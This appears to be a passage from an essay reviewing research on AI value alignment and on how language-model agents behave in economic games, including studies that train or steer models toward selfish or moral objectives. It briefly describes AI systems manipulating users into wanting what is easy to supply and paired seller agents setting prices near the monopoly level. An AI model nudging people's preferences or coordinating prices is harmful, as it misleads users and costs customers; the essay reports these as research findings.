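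Defenders of preferences can add that every alternative requires someone to choose the norms. If an assistant refuses to pay for a fine that its user wants to impose and the rules allow, somebody, perhaps a government or a company with its own commercial interests, has decided that her reasons are not good enough. The differences between cities in antisocial punishment also suggest that people do not share the same norms everywhere.

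Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers already choose norms. People who compare a language model's answers are usually judging how helpful, harmless or truthful the answers are, rather than reporting what they would like for themselves. Their ratings therefore show how well an answer meets a standard the developer picked. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes the same view and adds that the ratings do not update as users and the world change.

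Changing preferences are a more serious problem for Russell's objective. A system can satisfy people's preferences very well by talking or nudging them into wanting what it can easily supply. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, gives this as one reason why satisfied preferences may stop being evidence of well-being. Including preferences about the far future does not solve the problem. If someone's wishes would change in one direction with the assistant and in another without it, she may endorse her preferences at each stage in both cases, so the designers need some other ground for calling one of the changes manipulation.

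Preferences also don't determine how to weigh one person against another. Whoever runs a system for many people has to choose the weights, as the case of Ann and Bob illustrates. Russell's approach therefore needs norms as well as preferences when a system serves more than one person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its norms. They think, plausibly, that people can agree more easily on a list of requirements than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Where people cannot agree, they suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree on, or letting each person run their own system if it hardly affects anyone else. But using hypothetical agreement requires someone to judge what people would have agreed on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge that disagreement is most dangerous when a system does substantial harm to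 others, and separate systems don't solve that case.

The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. A good assistant still has to learn what its user wants, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to a system that maximises a learned reward in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They disagree with Russell mainly about what should guide an assistant when its user's wishes would harm someone, are still changing, or do not rank the options.

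### How alignment researchers define values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined what researchers mean by aligning AI with human values. They began with four highly cited papers, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two people read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

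| What the paper does | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Does not identify whose values it means | 91% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Uses utility maximisation, openly or implicitly | 87% |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% |
| Bases values on principles | 9% |

The sample partly explains these figures. At least three of the four starting papers are about training systems with human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. The review therefore describes an influential line of research better than the whole field. Some of its questions were also very open to interpretation. Readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles, and 75% of the time on whether it defined values. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treated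 values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers treat values as static is unreliable.

The missing definitions matter because systems trained on the four objectives would respond differently to the same request. If a paper reports aligning a model with "human values" and measures this by how often raters prefer its answers, readers can't tell whether the model would help a user punish someone. One of the four starting papers described its result more precisely, as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its own labellers and researchers.

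Edelman and colleagues propose replacing plain rankings with thick models of value, which also represent the reasons behind a ranking. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. A thick model would distinguish these motives. It might also record that she values honesty because it makes trust possible, so that a system could work out what honesty requires in a situation she has never faced. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant learns that by health she means vitality and joy, not living as long as possible.

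They also find written principles inadequate, including the constitutions some developers give their models. Plain text can state a reason, but it doesn't specify what counts as a value or how values support one another, so they expect vague principles to fail in new situations and need constant patching. They admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

A thick model of the woman who fined the cheat might record that she wants him to pay because he broke a rule that everyone else kept. An assistant using this model would fine him once, and would not fine a poorer stranger who had done nothing wrong. But its designers would first have to learn her reason, and they could not infer it from the dollar she spent.

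## Language-model agents given selfish, social and moral objectives

Developers who cannot learn a user's reasons from her choices can still decide in advance what an assistant should pursue. Some economists do this by training language models on decisions generated by a utility function, using the two models of human motivation as specifications for software. The effect of this training is clear only when compared with how language models play the same games without it.

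### Language models as dictators

The Federal Reserve paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten freely downloadable models in the dictator game. The models, all from 2024 or 2025 and well behind today's best, included Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 and several from Mistral and Microsoft. Most gave away close to half the money, about twice the average human gift, but Gemma 3 gave nothing.

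The role in the prompt mattered a great deal for some models, but the size of the sum hardly mattered. The table shows the estimated share of the money that each model gave, or advised a dictator to give.

| Model | Advising the dictator | Told to play "Player A" | Addressed directly as the dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
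| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mistral Small 3.1 split the money almost equally when it played the role itself, but when it advised a user, it in effect treated the user as self-interested.

Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's function to the offers and concluded that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. Their estimates of β, the dislike of being ahead, run from about 1.5 to 3.7 for every model they could fit except Llama 4 Maverick. These all exceed Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1, but the data cannot support such precise estimates. The offers provide only two measurements, how quickly choices become less frequent on each side of an equal split, to estimate three unknowns: α, β and the reliability of choice, ρ. With utility measured in units of the whole sum, an α of 0.25, a β of 0.75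 and a ρ of 5 predict exactly the same offers as an α of 1, a β of 1 and a ρ of 2.5. Equal splits therefore indicate that β is above one half, but they don't show by how much.

The models' explanations raise another doubt, because they seem to repeat what economists have written about a similar game, the ultimatum game. Phi 4's explanation for a gift of 40% was that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3, another model, justified a minimal offer on the grounds that the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game. In the game the models were playing, a refusal would have left the dictator with everything, so acceptance was irrelevant.

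Cook and colleagues tried to avoid this by disguising the game as a currency trade, in which a trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount. Both Llama 4 models then gave nothing. This need not contradict the models' equal splits, since Wicksteed's non-tuism predicts the same change in generous people.

### When the payoffs change

A stricter test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer no longer earns the most points. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with twelve downloadable models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In his version of the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder who wants only money should now refuse 37 points and accept 45. Only the one model trained specifically for reasoning switched from refusing to accepting at the right point. Two others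 moved part of the way towards it, two moved in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold. In a separate game, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models playing a public goods game mostly fined the players who had contributed more, and contributions fell slightly when fines were possible. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, fined low contributors instead. Revenge explains part of such antisocial punishment among students, but it does not explain the models' fines, because they followed the same pattern in the first round, before anyone had been fined.

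Commercial models differ from one another just as widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 56%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 48% and its small GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine and never in round ten, as a selfish player would after building up trust. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. That would fit a preference for cooperating, but as Affonso acknowledges, the model may not have applied backward induction.

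All three companies have since released newer models, which may not play the same way. Affonso found that the cooperation rate of Google's models rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. An update that a user never thought about can therefore change how their assistant treats other people.

### Steering a model from inside

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, for the causes of giving. The model gave away 46% of the money with a neutral prompt, 49% when told to be generous and 22% when told to be selfish. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts.

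They then kept the generous prompt but set some of these features to their values under the selfish prompt. Changing about 330 features that are most active in step-by-step reasoning tasks cut the average gift by 10 points, while changing a similar number associated with quick, intuitive tasks cut it by 1 point.

The researchers also combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could add to or subtract from the model's activity. They had derived it from the dictator game, but it affected other games too. In a trust game, where an investor sends money to a partner who may return some, the model invested 16% of its money normally, 43% with the adjustment added and 3% with it subtracted. Answers to arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment does not just make the model give larger numbers.

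This is better evidence of a general disposition than any single gift. But the features come from a contrast between two instructions, "generous" and "selfish", so they may represent the behavior the model was instructed to show. The experiment does not distinguish concern for a recipient from compliance with a rule about sharing. Warm glow and commitment make the same distinction hard to draw in people.

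### Training on two utility functions

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, first posted in July 2025, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as *homo economicus* and another to act as *homo moralis*, Alger and Weibull's agent who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone did the same. They used the August 2024 version, which is now several generations old.

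Without this training, GPT-4o almost always cooperated, whatever the payoffs, even though it predicted that other players would cooperate only about half the time. Prompts telling it to be selfish or Kantian did not make it respond sensibly to the payoffs. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly cooperated at all, but this tendency may depend on the setting. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) describes a simulated city where o3-mini agents mostly put their own interests first, but did so less when they could read one another's messages.

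Each of the new agents learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The agent might have either role. In one example, both players get 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. Lu and colleagues assumed that other players behave like the people in an earlier experiment, where 28% of second players repaid cooperation and 11% cooperated after a defection. A selfish first player then expects

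- 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating
- 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting

so it cooperates. As second player it defects, because 90 is more than 81. The moral agent, trained with κ at 0.5, gives up those 9 points. If everyone repaid cooperation, each player would get 81, but if everyone cooperated first and defected second, each would average only 62.

The researchers tested both agents on new payoffs and on two games that were not in the training data. In the ultimatum game, refusing gave each player 10 points instead of nothing.

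| | People | GPT-4o | *Homo economicus* | *Homo moralis* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Repays cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Accepts 15 when the proposer keeps 85 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |
| Estimated β, dislike of being ahead | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Estimated κ, Kantian weight | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents differed as intended. The moral agent's formula favors answering cooperation with defection in only one case, where taking turns exploiting each other yields a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation. In that case, the agent did usually defect, returning cooperation only 32% of the time. But the selfish agent always cooperated as first player, even when its own predictions about the other player implied that it would do better by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training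 set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was correct.

A more serious failure occurred in the ultimatum game, where the agent trained to maximise its own payoff refused 15 points every time, even though refusing brought it only 10. Refusing was not optimal under either utility function. People accepted the same offer 81% of the time, although human refusals in this game did much to discredit the model of economic man.

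### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues next gave the agents a dilemma about self-driving cars. The car always carries the agent and one other passenger, and it must kill either both of them or 20 pedestrians. The agent rates how likely it would be, from 0 to 100, to buy a car programmed to save the most lives.

| The other passenger | GPT-4o | *Homo economicus* | *Homo moralis* |
|---|---|---|---|
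| A family member | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| A co-worker | 71 | 88 | 67 |

The moral agent treated the two passengers alike, as a rule that applies to everyone might require. Lu and colleagues consider the selfish agent's answers consistent with self-interest, but its utility function doesn't include relatives. An agent that cared only about itself should have wanted a car that protects its passengers in both cases, and this one rated its chance of buying such a car at about zero. The answers behind its average of 20 were also erratic, since their spread is possible only if it answered 0 in four sessions out of five and 100 in the rest.

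In the last test, two copies of the same agent acted as rival sellers in a market and set prices for 300 rounds, in three separate runs. One prompt stressed protecting long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival raises sales. Two sellers who each maximise their own profit in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist owning both would charge 1.93.

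| Both sellers | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, exploration prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| *Homo economicus* | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| *Homo moralis* | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The wording of the prompt changed prices at least as much as the training did. Switching prompts moved each pair's price by 0.20 to 0.31, while the prices set by different kinds of agent given the same prompt differed by at most 0.20.

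Lu and colleagues see the moral agent's low prices as a result of its Kantian preferences. Its utility function in fact favours higher prices than selfishness does. A seller who asks what it would earn if its rival charged the same price gets the best answer at the monopoly price, and the customers' losses do not count because customers are not players. In a single round with the study's demand curve, two such sellers would settle at the price *p* that solves

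4(*p* − 1)(1 − (1 + κ)*s*) = 1

where *s* is the share of potential customers who buy from each seller at that price. The solution is 1.47 when κ is 0, 1.93 when κ is 1, and about 1.71 at the 0.5 used in training. The moral agent charged less than 1.71 under both prompts. It may have picked up a general association with fair dealing instead of the calculation in its examples.

Three of the researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, argue in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that an explicit utility function lets outsiders inspect a developer's choice, because they can ask how much weight it gives to guilt or envy. They are right that this is clearer than a promise to align a model with human values. But a regulator who had approved the *homo economicus* formula would not have expected the agent to refuse 15 free points. That refusal shows why developers would need the tests the paper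 proposes, which put agents through unfamiliar games before deployment and again whenever the model or its prompt changes.

Even those tests might not fully capture a model's preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from models' answers to questions with their choices in games. The two did not fully match even in final rounds, where planning ahead cannot explain the difference. The mismatch was most consistent in the weight the models gave to their own money.

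### What people expect of a delegate

None of these experiments measures what the people affected would consider acceptable. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured this in representative samples in Britain and the United States, using Krupka and Weber's method of paying raters when their answer matches the most common one. Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

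In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated every way of dividing £10 in the dictator game. Some rated a human dictator, and others rated a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice, but the model was judged more harshly than the human for every gift from nothing to £7. The difference in ratings was 0.10 for giving nothing, 0.21 for giving £4 and 0.20 for an equal split. Since participants rated the model lower even for an equal split, part of the objection may be to delegating the decision at all.

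The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Their ratings did not differ significantly between a person who refused and a model that refused on a person's behalf. They thought it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than one from a human, but they found it more appropriate to refuse an offer of more than half if a model had made it.

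Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people want a delegate to be neither mean to others nor too generous with its user's money. The first conclusion counts against a *homo economicus* delegate, which would give nothing in the dictator game. The second conclusion is less certain. If a model offers 8 out of 10 and the responder refuses, the user loses the 2 she would have kept, so a refusal does not protect her from her assistant's generosity. Raters may have thought such an offer was a malfunction.

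The differences are modest on a scale that spans two points, and the raters were onlookers with no money at stake. Their ratings are evidence about the norms a delegate would encounter, which matters most to designers who want an assistant to follow the norms of its role. They don't show what a particular user would want, since she might want her assistant to bargain harder than the raters would approve of, or to give more.
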